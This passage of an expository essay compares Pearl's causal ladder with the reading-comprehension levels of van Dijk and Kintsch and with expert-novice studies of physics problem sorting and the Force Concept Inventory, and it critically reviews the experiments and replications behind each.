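Under either model, half of the houses with each kind of box burn, so the observations match. Assigning the boxes at random would not help, because half of each group would still burn, and setting fire to houses would reveal nothing about the boxes. If a particular house with an old box burned, its walls must have been damp, because under both models a house with an old box burns only when $U$ is 1. With a new box, that house would still have burned under the damp model but would have survived under the mismatch model. The models therefore differ on whether a new box would have saved the house, which is what its owner is most likely to ask. Recording the damp would distinguish the models, but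 a bigger trial of the same kind would not.

Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved in 2022 that these pairs are not unusual. They consider models in which each variable is a function of other variables and of unobserved factors that have some probability distribution. Any such model fixes the answers to all questions of all three kinds. Answers at a higher level always determine those below, since an association is what one gets from an intervention that changes nothing, and an intervention is a counterfactual without any facts about the particular case. Bareinboim and colleagues say that the hierarchy *collapses* for a model if all the answers at one level are also enough to determine all the answers at a higher one. They prove that the models for which this happens form a set of measure zero, which means, roughly, that a model drawn at random has zero probability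 of being one of them.

So complete knowledge of associations is almost never enough to work out the effects of interventions, and complete knowledge of interventions is almost never enough to work out counterfactuals. Adding assumptions often makes these steps possible. For example, an investigator who knows that no roof caught fire directly can rule out the roof model and use the records to predict what repairs would do. In Wei's logic, a higher standard includes a lower one by definition. The result about Pearl's ladder is stronger because it also shows that the upper levels contain something the lower levels lack.

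But the theorem is about complete sets of answers, which no person has. A toddler may know that pressing a switch turns on the light without knowing how often lights are on, and an insurer may know how often houses burn without knowing what any repair would do. People can also answer individual questions at all three levels without mastering the lower levels first. The boy can say that his house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. This answers a counterfactual question, the highest kind on Pearl's ladder, but he can do it by rewording his father's sentence.

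## Reading a text: wording, stated meaning and the situation described

Readers can often answer questions about a passage just by rearranging its sentences, so correct answers on a reading test don't always show understanding. In 1983 the linguist Teun van Dijk and the psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed a theory that distinguishes remembering a text from learning about its subject. In their theory, readers form three mental representations. The *surface form* is the exact wording and grammar. The *textbase* is the meaning that the text states, however it is phrased. The *situation model* is a mental picture of what the text is about, built from the text and the reader's prior knowledge.

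A reader who parses a text grasps its surface form (the wording) and its textbase (the stated meaning). If the text describes something with working parts, she may also gain causal understanding by building a situation model, a mental representation of what the text describes.

### Two sentences about the heart

Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, illustrate the theory with two sentences from a lesson on the circulation of the blood. Each half of the heart has an upper chamber, the atrium, and a lower one, the ventricle. According to the lesson, blood can flow down from the atria because the walls between them and the ventricles have openings. The openings are called "valves" because they open only one way, like trapdoors, to let blood through. A reader who remembers the surface form well would notice if someone changed "openings" to "holes".

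Researchers write out a textbase as a list of *propositions*, units of meaning that each link an action, property or relation to the things it applies to. Kintsch and Rawson find nine in the two sentences:

1. Blood flows down from the atria into the ventricles.
2. The reason for (1) is (3).
3. The walls between the atria and the ventricles have openings.
4. The name of the openings is "valves".
5. The reason for (4) is (6).
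6. The valves open in one direction.
7. In respect of (6), the valves are like trapdoors.
8. The purpose of (6) is (9).
9. Blood passes through the openings.

Even making this list takes some inference, since the lesson at one point refers to the atria and ventricles only as "them". The propositions form a network because they refer to the same things. For example, (4) and (6) are both about valves. *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (Kintsch and van Dijk, 1978), which first set out the idea, also included the gist of longer stretches of text, so the textbase of the whole lesson would record that this part is about valves.

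Propositions (2), (5) and (8) give reasons, so a textbase can contain a correct explanation. A reader who has only the textbase can say that blood gets into the ventricles because there are openings. Kintsch and Rawson think such a reader might reproduce the sentences by rote but could not make correct inferences about how the heart works.

They draw the situation model as a diagram of a heart in two halves, each with a valve between its atrium and ventricle. The two sentences don't mention the halves, so the reader has to remember them from earlier in the lesson or already know about them. With the diagram in mind, she can see there must be two of these valves. If she also knows that the ventricles squeeze blood out of the heart, she can infer that a valve that failed to close would let some blood back into the atrium.

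Kintsch used a similar example about babies who look purple because they have a septal defect, a hole in the wall between the two halves of the heart. The text's nine propositions don't help to explain the colour. But a reader who pictures the two halves and knows that only one receives blood fresh from the lungs can see that the hole lets the two supplies mix.

### Telling the three apart in a test

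Charles Fletcher and Susan Chrysler tested for all three representations in 1990 by asking people to choose between two words. *Modeling Multiple Levels of Text Representation* (Frank, Koppen and colleagues, 2007) describes one of Fletcher and Chrysler's stories, about a rich man called George. His art treasures, from cheapest to most expensive, are a Persian rug, a painting, a necklace, a vase and a statue. After reading ten such stories, people saw one sentence from each without its last word. The sentence from George's story was about his wife's anger that the necklace had cost more than the carpet.

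Some readers had to choose between the endings "carpet" and "rug", which mean the same here, so only memory of the wording could help. Others chose between "carpet" and "painting". The necklace cost more than both, so readers had to remember which comparison the story stated. A third choice was between "carpet" and "vase". The vase cost more than the necklace, so readers who knew the order of prices could rule it out. People did better than chance with "rug", better still with "painting" and best with "vase".

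Frank and colleagues call this compelling evidence for three levels, but the results also fit a simpler explanation. Each successive wrong word differs from the right one in more ways, and people with a single imprecise memory of the story would find bigger differences easier to spot. A stronger test would make one representation better while making another worse.

Schmalhofer and Glavanov (1986), in *Three Components of Understanding a Programmer's Manual*, tried to do this by giving readers different goals. Colorado undergraduates who knew nothing about LISP, a programming language, all studied the same 742-word introduction to it. Half expected to write a summary afterwards, and half expected to write and check LISP expressions. In the first experiment, with 64 students, the summary group took 407 seconds on average and the programming group 326. The summary group spent longest per word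 on the general paragraphs, such as the outline, while the programming group spent longest on those that introduced LISP's basic concepts.

In the second experiment, another 64 students studied the manual for nine minutes each, then judged whether test sentences had appeared in it word for word. In one original sentence, PSY100 was a legal atom (a basic unit of LISP data) that concludes with a number. In the paraphrase, it ended with a numeral. In a third version, it began with a letter, which is true but a different statement. The false version was about "PSY.100", which is not a legal atom because of the dot. The correct answer was yes only for the originals.

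| Test sentence | Same wording | Same statement | True of LISP | "Yes" from summary group | "Yes" from programming group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | yes | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| Paraphrase | no | yes | yes | 73.2% | 63.6% |
| Different but true | no | no | yes | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| False | no | no | no | 16.5% | 16.1% |

Each row loses one thing that the row above has, so Schmalhofer and Glavanov used the drop between rows to measure a representation. They expressed the drop as

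$$d' = z(p_1) - z(p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the proportions of "yes" answers to the two kinds of sentence and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If people said yes equally often to both, $d'$ is zero. For the summary group, the drop from true to false sentences gives about 0.95. The published figure is 1.15, because Schmalhofer and Glavanov worked out $d'$ for each student and then averaged.

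| Group | Wording | Textbase | Situation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | −0.10 | 0.84 | 1.15 |
| Programming | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

The summary group remembered more of what the manual stated, and the programming group had the better situation model. Overall the two groups did about equally well, so neither had simply read more deeply. A single memory that is stronger in some readers than in others would not produce this pattern.

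The evidence for the pattern is weaker than the table suggests. In a third experiment, another 64 students spent about 15 minutes on an unrelated text before the test. Memory for the wording disappeared, and the groups no longer differed reliably in their memory of what the manual stated. The programming group still had the better situation model. When Schmalhofer and Glavanov analysed the second and third experiments together, the effect of the reading goal on the balance between the representations was only marginally significant.

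The test sentences don't quite isolate the situation model either. Changing "PSY100" to "PSY.100" makes the sentence false, but it also changes a name the student had read. A student who remembered "PSY100" could reject the false sentence without knowing any rule about dots. Schmalhofer and Glavanov chose changes that are hard to notice, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

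They also considered whether readers might store only propositions and work out during the test whether a sentence is plausible. On that theory, the programming group did better on the situation model because it had stored more propositions about the details of LISP. But then the group should also have remembered those details better as statements, and in the second experiment it remembered them worse. This is a good objection, though it depends on the result that disappeared after the 15-minute delay.

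### What readers keep after four days

In *Sentence Memory*, Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990) used forgetting to separate the three representations. They used 18 stories of 150 to 200 words about familiar activities. In one, a man called Nick decides to go to the movies and looks in the newspaper to see what is playing. Different groups were tested straight after reading, or 40 minutes, two days or four days later. They were shown five kinds of sentence and said whether they had seen each sentence before: sentences from the story, paraphrases, inferences that readers reliably draw, new sentences that suited the story and new sentences unrelated to it.

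Kintsch and colleagues measured memory for wording by comparing original sentences with paraphrases, the textbase by comparing paraphrases with inferences, and the situation model by comparing inferences with new sentences that suited the story. People grew more likely to say yes to any sentence as the days passed, so the researchers corrected for this using unrelated sentences as a baseline. Memory for wording was detectable only in the immediate test. The textbase was strong at first and weakened, but was still above zero after four days. The situation model stayed high and roughly constant throughout.

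Richter and Singer (2017) treat it as established that the surface form fades quickly and situation models last. Kintsch and colleagues were more careful, noting that people in other experiments have remembered wording for a long time or forgotten situations, and that rates of forgetting depend on the material and the task. Other memory theorists have since argued that one forgetting curve fits all three representations. On that view, readers might forget wording first only because they initially store it weakly.

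The situation model may have stayed steady partly because the stories described familiar activities. Someone who remembered only that Nick went to the movies could accept "Nick wanted to see a film" four days later by relying on what she knew about moviegoing before she read the story. The comparison with new sentences that suit the story controls for some of this, but a sentence can suit the story without being part of the usual sequence of events. Kintsch and colleagues chose familiar activities on purpose, because for most texts nobody knows in advance what situation model a reader will build.

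They also built a computer simulation of a reader's memory for the start of Nick's story, using a network in which activation spreads between connected elements. The more activation reaches a test sentence, the more familiar it seems. The original sentence about looking at the newspaper scored 347, and a paraphrase scored 300. "Nick wanted to see a film" scored 256, "Nick bought the newspaper" 228 and "Nick went swimming" 153. The film sentence scored higher than the one about buying the newspaper because wanting to see a film is a normal step in going to the movies.

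By this measure, "Nick wore pants" would score no higher than the swimming sentence, although readers can be surer of it than of the purchase. Kintsch and colleagues thought real readers would respond the same way. They concluded that inferences are not all alike and that experimenters have to pick typical ones. A score for "true inferences" therefore depends partly on which ones the experimenter chose.

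Another experiment in the same paper compared two groups who had the same text in memory but different background knowledge. Its 39 participants studied short texts about LISP. About half had never programmed, while the others knew Pascal, another programming language, and so understood the general idea of a function. Given enough time, both groups accepted 93 or 94 per cent of sentences from the texts as true. When judging correct inferences, the beginners tended to accept them at first and then became less sure, whereas the Pascal programmers accepted them increasingly often. The beginners could check a sentence against what they had read, but thinking longer about a new sentence seems to have confused them.

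### Whether the three form a ladder

The three representations do not work as cumulative grades of what someone currently has in mind, because a person can have a situation model without the textbase or the surface form. After two days, Zimny's readers had situation models but no detectable memory of the wording. People can also form a situation model without reading anything, as a mechanic does by working on engines.

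Readers cannot build a situation model from a text without making out its words, but van Dijk and Kintsch did not think that readers finish one representation before starting another. In a passage that the psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher quotes, they wrote that readers use a situation model "at the same time" as they represent the textbase. The simulation by Kintsch and colleagues similarly adds wording and propositions as each group of words arrives, and immediately links any familiar parts of the situation. Only new parts wait until the end of the sentence, when it becomes clear where they belong.

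The two sets of experiments disagree about which representation people can use first when judging a test sentence. Schmalhofer and Glavanov estimated that information from the situation model started to help after about 0.7 seconds, and information from the textbase after about 1.8 seconds. Kintsch and colleagues concluded that the situation model contributes late. The different tasks may explain the disagreement. Schmalhofer and Glavanov measured the situation model by how well people told true statements from false ones, and readers may spot a false one immediately. Kintsch and colleagues measured how long people took to accept a correct inference, which required them to connect several facts.

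It is also unclear whether the three levels are separate things that can be ranked. Kintsch and colleagues describe the surface form, textbase and situation model as three sets of relations that the same elements can have. In a text about Nick's trip to the movies, for example, Nick is a word in a sentence, a participant in a proposition and a character in the situation, but the reader need not store him three times. Kintsch and Rawson likewise use the word "levels" for convenience, without claiming that readers store the levels separately.

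Frank and colleagues go further and treat the textbase as only a temporary step between words and situations. Their computer model covers a tiny world in which two children, Bob and Jilly, play games, get tired and stay in when it rains. It represents whole situations by how likely they are to occur together, without using propositions that have separate parts. It can infer events that a story leaves out, in ways that match many findings about human readers. But the world has only 14 basic events, so the model shows only that inference without propositions is possible on that scale.

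### When a clearer text teaches less

McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, found that a text that is easier to follow doesn't help every reader, which suggests that comprehension is more than one thing. They varied the coherence of science texts for junior high school students, meaning how explicitly a text connects its ideas. A writer can improve *local* coherence by replacing a vague "it" with a name or adding a "because" between two sentences, and *global* coherence by adding headings or stating how each part bears on the topic.

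In their first experiment, students read one of three versions of a biology text and did better with the globally coherent version and with fuller explanations. In the second, students read one of four versions of a text that combined high or low local coherence with high or low global coherence, and the researchers took background knowledge into account. Students who knew little about the topic learned more from the coherent text, while those who knew a lot learned more from the least coherent one.

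McNamara and colleagues think the gaps made the knowledgeable students work. Suppose a text reads: "The valves open in one direction. The ventricles contract. Blood leaves through the arteries." A student who knows something about pumps can work out that the closed valves stop the blood from flowing back up, and doing so connects the sentences to what she knows. If the text had told her, she might have read on without thinking. A student without that knowledge can't fill the gap and is left with three unconnected statements.

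The result depended on how the researchers measured comprehension. Students wrote down all they could remember and answered questions whose answers were in the text, tasks that mostly reflect the textbase. They also answered questions that needed inferences or problem-solving, and sorted key words from the text into groups to show how they organised the ideas. These tasks mostly reflect the situation model, and the benefits of the extra work appeared mainly here. A teacher who checked only what students remembered could miss these benefits and might conclude that the coherent text was best for everyone.

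The tasks don't fully separate the two representations. A student who understands a topic well can often reconstruct a forgotten sentence and write it down as if she remembered it. Another may answer an inference question correctly because she knew the answer before she read the text. Kintsch and Rawson accept that test questions differ in how much they depend on memory or on deeper understanding, and that some depend on both. They recommend using several measures together.

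Later studies have not consistently reproduced the advantage of less coherent texts. In *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (2020), McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, including Danielle McNamara, gave 511 high school students a reading assessment on either ecosystems or women's suffrage, in a version with high or low cohesion (a near synonym of coherence). On ecosystems, students scored 46.1 per cent with the more cohesive texts and 45.3 per cent with the less cohesive ones. On women's suffrage, the scores were 33.9 and 34.4 per cent. Background knowledge predicted scores well, and knowledge of concepts mattered more than knowledge of basic facts. But cohesion made little difference, and its effect did not depend on how much students knew.

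McCarthy and colleagues write that they "failed to replicate" the earlier findings. They had changed the cohesion of the texts as a whole without checking whether the changes affected the passages students needed for particular questions. The assessment also guided students through the reading, which might have made up for gaps in the text. Both are plausible explanations for the failure to replicate, and both imply that the effect disappears easily. With more than 500 students, chance seems unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

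Two of McCarthy's co-authors had already narrowed the claim in 2007, in a study of 143 college students. Knowledgeable students gained from the less cohesive text only if they were less skilled readers. Skilled readers with the same knowledge did better with the cohesive text, perhaps because they make connections even without gaps to prompt them. The interaction between cohesion and knowledge appeared only on questions about what the text stated, whereas in 1996 the benefits had appeared mainly on tasks that called for a situation model.

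Two other studies support the general idea but not all of its details. In *Students' genre expectations and the effects of text cohesion on reading comprehension*, weaker readers gained from global cohesion, while stronger readers scored the same with or without it. In *Reverse Cohesion Effect in Second-Language Reading Comprehension* (2020), 20 Japanese undergraduates read texts in English. The less proficient recalled more from cohesive texts, and the most proficient tended to recall more from less cohesive ones. But 20 people are too few to settle much, and free recall is the measure that McNamara and colleagues had linked to the textbase. There is better evidence that clear texts help weaker readers than that they harm stronger ones. It is also uncertain which kind of question would reveal any harm, which is a problem for the claim that each kind of question measures its own level.

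### Surface and deep approaches to reading

McNamara and colleagues explain their results by how actively students read. Ference Marton and Roger Säljö had studied this at the University of Gothenburg in 1976. They had students read an article about a plan to raise pass rates at Swedish universities. Its author argued that only certain groups of students had low pass rates, so the universities should take measures for those groups alone. Marton and Säljö then asked the students what the article was about, how they had read it and what they had been trying to do as they read.

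They sorted the answers into four categories. The best answers gave the author's point. Others reported that the measures should differ between groups, or merely that the universities should do something. The poorest mentioned only that pass rates differed. The students described two main ways of reading. In a *surface approach*, the student concentrates on the text itself and tries to memorise it for the questions she expects. In a *deep approach*, she looks for what the author means. No student who took a surface approach gave the author's point.

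The terms are easy to confuse with van Dijk and Kintsch's. An approach is what a reader tries to do, while the surface form and the situation model are what she ends up with. The result can differ from what the reader was trying to do, since Schmalhofer and Glavanov's students who expected only to write a summary still formed a strong situation model.

Marton and Säljö also tried to change students' approach to reading by inserting questions into a text. Questions about details pushed students towards a surface approach. Another group had to summarise each part and explain how it related to the whole, which should have encouraged a deep approach. Some did read that way, but others learned a recipe for producing the summaries without thinking much about the content, like the pupil who memorised one for circuits.

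The students in the 1976 interviews described their reading after the event, and someone who had understood the article might well remember looking for its meaning even if she hadn't. The interviews also can't show whether the approach led to the understanding. A student who knows little about universities may fall back on memorising because she can't follow the argument, in which case her lack of knowledge explains both her surface approach and her poor answer.

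Other critics object to how educators have used the distinction. Marton and Säljö described how students responded to a particular task, but many later writers used "surface" and "deep" to describe types of student. Tamsin Haggis argued in 2003 that the model had come to reflect what academics value, so students with other reasons for studying looked deficient.

Research on Chinese students challenged the link between memorising and a surface approach. Many of them memorised a great deal but did well on tests of understanding. When Marton and two colleagues interviewed Chinese teachers in the 1990s, the teachers distinguished mechanical memorising from memorising that aids understanding. They said that a person can reread a text many times and find something new each time. To an observer, someone studying this way might look just like a student learning the words by rote.

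## Sorting physics problems: what experts see that beginners do not

Two people can understand every word of a physics problem and still picture different things. One may picture a block on a ramp, and the other energy that friction gradually uses up. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) looked for such differences in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* by asking people to sort problems into groups without solving them.

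The experts were eight advanced doctoral students in physics, and the beginners were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person sorted 24 textbook problems on cards into groups by how one would solve them, without pencil or paper. The experts made 8.4 groups on average and the beginners 8.6, but the experts took longer, about 45 seconds a problem compared with 30. They also based their groups on different things. Six of the beginners had a group for springs and four had one for ramps. No expert had a group for ramps, but six had one for Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration), six for energy and six for momentum.

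One ramp problem shows both ways of sorting. A 4-kilogram block starts up a slope with 128 joules of energy, and the solver has to find how far it slides. Seven beginners grouped it with another problem about a block on a slope. Six experts grouped it with a problem with no slope, in which a compressed spring pushes a 2-kilogram block across a table and the solver has to find the friction. In both problems, the block starts with a known amount of energy and has lost all of it when it stops. The spring holds 2.25 joules, which friction uses up over 60 centimetres of table. On the slope, friction and gravity together use up about 30 joules per metre, so the block stops after about 4.3 metres.

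Chi and colleagues then wrote a set of 20 problems that roughly crossed the objects (such as springs, ramps and pulleys) with the principles (forces, energy and momentum). Two of them are identical until the last sentence. A man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block on the other side. One version asks for his speed when he lands, and the other for the tension in the rope. Suppose the man weighs 80 kilograms, the block weighs 60 and he starts 5 metres up. The energy he loses in falling, minus what the block gains in rising, all goes into movement:

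$$(80-60)\times 9.8\times 5=\tfrac{1}{2}(80+60)\,v^2$$

This gives a speed of about 3.7 metres per second. The tension doesn't appear in the equation, so the solver has to calculate it from the forces on the man or the block, and it comes to 672 newtons.

The researchers described how four people sorted this set. A student with one mechanics course grouped four problems together because each had a hanging block, although two called for forces and two for energy. He also labelled two problems "conservation of energy" because their wording mentioned energy, though both depended mainly on momentum. A physics professor, who had spent a good deal of time on how to solve the problems, matched the researchers' classification on all but one. A graduate student differed on four problems. A fourth-year physics student was in between, using principles but putting force problems with pulleys, springs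 and ramps in separate groups.

Four people is a small sample, and the classification is open to question. Someone can also find the falling man's speed by working out the forces and then his acceleration. Chi and colleagues knew that some problems could be solved both ways, and listed these under whichever principle gave the simplest solution. They attributed the graduate student's disagreements with the classification to gaps in his knowledge, but some of his choices might have been workable methods that it left out.

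A third task examined people's knowledge more directly by giving two experts and two beginners three minutes each to say everything they could about various kinds of problem, including ramp problems. One beginner talked about the angle, the block's mass and the friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. One expert started with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, explained when each applies, and then described much the same features of ramps as the beginner had. The difference was that she had connected those facts to principles and to the conditions for using them.

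### Repeating the experiment

Researchers have since given sorting tasks to dinosaur enthusiasts and wine tasters, and have compared experts with beginners reading computer code. In physics, the original result has been hard to reproduce. Henry Veldhuis gave four sets of problems to 94 introductory students, five more advanced students and 20 professors. He could draw no conclusion from the two sets that resembled ordinary textbook problems. In the other two sets, he varied the objects and the principles independently. The professors sorted these by principle, but the beginners' sorting was more complicated than sorting by objects alone.

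Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, had 403 introductory students in three classes, 21 graduate students and seven professors each sort 25 problems on paper. The cards from the 1981 study no longer existed, and Mason and Singh could identify only seven of its problems. The table compares the groups in the 1981 study with the 180 introductory students whose course used calculus.

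| Category | 1981 beginners (of 8) | 1981 experts (of 8) | Calculus-based students (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramps | 4 | 0 | 18% |
| Pulleys | 3 | 0 | 2% |
| Springs | 6 | 2 | 30% |
| Newton's second law | 0 | 6 | 38% |
| Energy principles | 0 | 6 | 73% |
| Momentum principles | 2 | 6 | 64% |

The calculus-based students didn't sort any of the seven old problems, and their set had fewer springs and pulleys, so the columns are not strictly comparable. But a class of 109 students whose course used only algebra sorted those seven along with 18 others, and 42 per cent of them had a category for energy principles. If each of the eight beginners in 1981 had been as likely to have one, the chance that none of them would is about 1 per cent. Mason and Singh suggest that the eight volunteers may have forgotten some of their physics. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, whose own sorting study appears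 below, suggest that teaching may have changed in response to the 1981 result.

Mason and Singh also rated every category, counting it as good only if it was based on a suitable principle. On average, the calculus-based students put 34.4 per cent of problems in good categories, and a comparable algebra-based class put 18.7 per cent. The graduate students did better than the calculus-based students, but many members of the two groups had similar scores. The gap between the professors and the graduate students was larger than the gap between the graduate students and the calculus-based class. The experts in the 1981 experiment were graduate students, so this evidence suggests that it compared beginners with people only partway to expertise.

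In one problem, a ball of putty swings down on a string from height $h_0$, hits an identical ball and sticks to it, and the two swing up together. Mechanical energy is conserved during the swings, but the collision turns some of it into heat, so the solver needs conservation of momentum for that part. The balls rise to a quarter of $h_0$, but using energy alone gives half. Most students in calculus-based physics and even many graduate students named only one of the two principles, while most professors named both.

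Someone who sorts problems poorly may still see the principle. One student whom Mason and Singh interviewed made a category for "friction" because so many problems involve forces that he found "force" too vague. Some professors chose the wrong principle when sorting, then corrected themselves when asked to outline a solution. The task therefore partly measures how people interpret "similar" and how carefully they read.

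It also measures how people like to sort. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, asked 18 professors and 23 students to sort 50 problems. For each pair of people they counted the pairs of problems that one person had grouped together and the other had not:

$$d_{rs}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left|X^{r}_{ij}-X^{s}_{ij}\right|$$

Here $X^{r}_{ij}$ is the number of piles in which person $r$ put problems $i$ and $j$ together, and the sum is halved because it counts every pair twice. If one person groups only problems 1 and 2, and another groups only 2 and 3, the distance between them is 2. The biggest source of variation was whether people made a few large piles or many small ones, and professors and students did not differ in this. Expertise was the second biggest source of variation.

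The measure itself probably accounts for some of that ranking. A pile of ten problems contains 45 pairs, while two piles of five contain only 20, so someone who makes large piles will be far from someone who makes small ones on this measure, even if both sort by principle. Still, Wolf and colleagues report that attempts to repeat the 1981 experiment fail more often than not, and that the failures go unpublished. In *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* (2012), they found that a few well-chosen problems can distinguish experts from beginners, but many other selections cannot. Perhaps the objects in ordinary textbook problems are a good guide to the principle, so sorting by objects produces much the same piles as sorting by principles.

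### Right answers without the principle

In their last task, Chi and colleagues asked two students with an A in mechanics to describe their basic approach to each problem. One problem was about a block that drops from height $X$ onto a spring and squashes it. One of the students wrote the block's weight as $Mg$ and the spring's push as $kx$, where $k$ is the spring's stiffness and $x$ the distance it is squashed, and set them equal. An expert instead compared the energy at the top with the energy in the spring at the bottom:

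$$Mg(X+x)=\tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$$

For a 1-kilogram block that falls 1 metre onto a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the student's equation gives a compression of 9.8 centimetres and the expert's gives 55. The student's equation leaves out the height of the drop. It would be correct for a block resting on the spring, so he would get full marks on an exam that covered only resting blocks.

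Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), in *Force Concept Inventory*, published a multiple-choice test designed to expose this kind of success. It has 29 questions, which require no calculation, and most of the wrong options express beliefs that students commonly hold. In one question, a large truck collides head-on with a small car, and students choose among five statements about the forces:

- the truck exerts a greater force on the car than the car exerts on the truck;
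- the car exerts the greater force;
- neither exerts a force, and the car gets smashed because it is in the way;
- the truck exerts a force on the car, but the car exerts none on the truck;
- each exerts the same force on the other.

The last answer is correct by Newton's third law. If the truck has ten times the mass of the car, the same force changes the car's speed ten times as quickly as the truck's, which is why the collision affects the car more. Students who think the heavier object exerts the greater force tend to choose the first or fourth option, and those who think obstacles exert no force tend to choose the third. These beliefs persist, and when Hestenes interviewed 16 students starting graduate mechanics, three did not understand the third law.

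Interviews with 20 high-school students showed that students fairly often chose the right option for the wrong reason, but rarely chose a wrong option when they had the relevant concept. A student could answer a question about friction correctly, for example, by knowing that friction opposes motion or by believing that a moving object uses up an inner supply of push. Hestenes and colleagues concluded that a score is an upper bound on how well a student understands Newton's ideas, except perhaps when it is above about 80 per cent.

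Teachers usually give the test before and after a course. The common way of comparing courses is the *normalised gain*, the fraction of the possible improvement that a class achieved:

$$g=\frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{100-\text{before}}$$

In the 1992 data, scores in a conventional physics course at Arizona State University rose from 52 to 63 per cent. That is 11 of a possible 48 points, a normalised gain ($g$) of 0.23. Scores in a preparatory course for weaker students, taught with newer methods, rose from 34 to 63 per cent, so its $g$ is 0.44. The preparatory course did nearly twice as well by normalised gain, but the two courses were equal by final score, which Hestenes and colleagues argued is all that matters in judging teaching.

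Richard Hake, a physicist at Indiana University, used this formula in 1998 to compare 62 introductory courses with about 6,500 students. The 14 traditional courses, which relied mainly on lectures and standard exercises, averaged a gain of 0.23. The other 48 used what he called interactive engagement, in which students work on problems and get immediate feedback by discussing them with classmates or teachers. They averaged 0.48. A course's gain was almost unrelated to its starting score, so the formula did not just favour well-prepared classes. But teachers had sent in their own results, and Hake acknowledged that those with good results were more likely to do so. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the methods from the effect of the enthusiasm of teachers who adopt new ones.

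Practice with textbook problems may add little to conceptual understanding. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied 27 Korean university students who had solved between 300 and 2,900 problems, with an average of about 1,500. The students handled formulas and mathematics without much trouble but still had many of the well-known difficulties with basic mechanics. The number of problems they had solved was only weakly related to their conceptual understanding. The sample was small and included nobody who had solved fewer than 300 problems, so the first 300 could have helped a great deal. Students who find the concepts hard may also solve more problems to compensate, which would hide a benefit of practice.

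Weak students show a similar gap on a single topic. *Exploring the connection between problem solving and conceptual understanding in Physics* reports an experiment in which low-performing students watched an animated solution to a hard rotation problem, then tried a calculation with the same structure and a conceptual question about the ideas behind it. Success on the calculation did not correlate with success on the conceptual question. Like the circuit pupil, the students could apply the steps to new numbers without knowing why they worked.

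### What the inventory measures

Hestenes and his co-authors divided the concept of force into six parts, including Newton's three laws and the different kinds of force, and assigned questions to each. Huffman and Heller (1995), in *What Does the Force Concept Inventory Actually Measure?*, checked whether students' answers followed this division. They used factor analysis, which uses the correlations between questions to find groups that students tend to get right or wrong together. Two questions that both depend on the third law, for example, should fall into the same group. Among 145 high-school students, the analysis found only two of the six groups, the third law and the kinds of force. Among 750 university students, it found only the kinds of force. Huffman and Heller suspected that the test measured scattered bits of knowledge rather than one coherent concept.

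Halloun and Hestenes replied later that year that the six parts describe the concept as a physicist has it. Students who have not yet acquired it hold a mixture of ideas and apply different ones in different situations, so there is no reason to expect their answers to fall into the same six groups. Testing physicists instead would not help, because they would get nearly everything right and their answers would differ too little to correlate.

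This defence works best for high scores, which are hard to get without the concept. It leaves the meaning of a middling score unclear. If a student who scores 50 per cent has no coherent concept of force, her score doesn't measure how much of the concept she has, and a rise from 40 to 50 may mean only that she now gets a few more situations right. Most of the class averages behind Hake's comparison are middling. The gains could still be a sound way to compare courses, because a class that answers more questions correctly has presumably learned something, but it is harder to say what it has learned.

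Later analyses of larger samples have not found the six parts either. *Extending Modified Module Analysis to Include Correct Responses* (2020) summarises several of them. In an analysis of 2,150 college students, one factor explained much of the variation, but the best model had five. Another analysis, of 427 students, found five factors before the course and six after it.

In *Multi-Dimensional Item Response Theory and the Force Concept Inventory* (2018), which used 4,716 tests, the best model had nine factors. Part of that structure came from the test's layout, in which several questions share one description or closely resemble each other. Removing those questions left six factors, but they had little relation to the structure of Newton's theory. A model built from experts' solutions did better than the original six-part division.

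A single factor dominates the results of the 2,150 tests, which gives some support for using a total score. This doesn't show that the factor is understanding of force, since general reasoning ability or careful reading could produce the same pattern. Hestenes and colleagues had dropped two questions from a draft because so many graduate students misread them.

Some test designers have concluded that factor analysis is the wrong tool. According to *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025), nobody can understand lift without understanding drag, so the researchers saw no point in looking for separate factors. That is reasonable, but skipping the analysis removes one of the few checks that could have shown the test's design to be wrong, and leaves the test's users more dependent on interviews.

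### Steps or a continuous scale

The experiments support fairly well the idea that experts organise their knowledge around principles, but they give much less support to the idea of a distinct step between beginners and experts. The fourth-year student sorted by principle and then by object, as one would expect if people changed gradually. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989), in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that similar objects misled experts too, though less often than beginners. Among beginners with the same experience, those who relied more on principles were also better at solving problems. Mason and Singh conclude that people lie on a continuum with several dimensions, of which skill at sorting is one.

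Even the difference in organisation has a rival explanation. Savelsbergh, de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler (2011), in *Choosing the right solution approach*, point out that beginners may know the types of problem well but fail to recognise which type they are facing, because they represent the situation in too little detail. They would then have the right categories but lack something like the situation model that readers build from a text.

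Hestenes and his co-authors treat 80 per cent on the inventory as the threshold for thinking about forces as Newton did, and say that only someone above it makes consistently correct choices. A class's average and standard deviation can't show whether such a threshold exists. A regular physics class at Harvard averaged 77 per cent with a standard deviation of 15, which would fit either one group spread evenly around the average or two tight clusters, at 62 and 92, with nobody near the threshold.

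*Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010) applies a method that gives each student a position $\theta$ on a continuous scale of proficiency. The chance of answering a question correctly is

$$P(\theta)=c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

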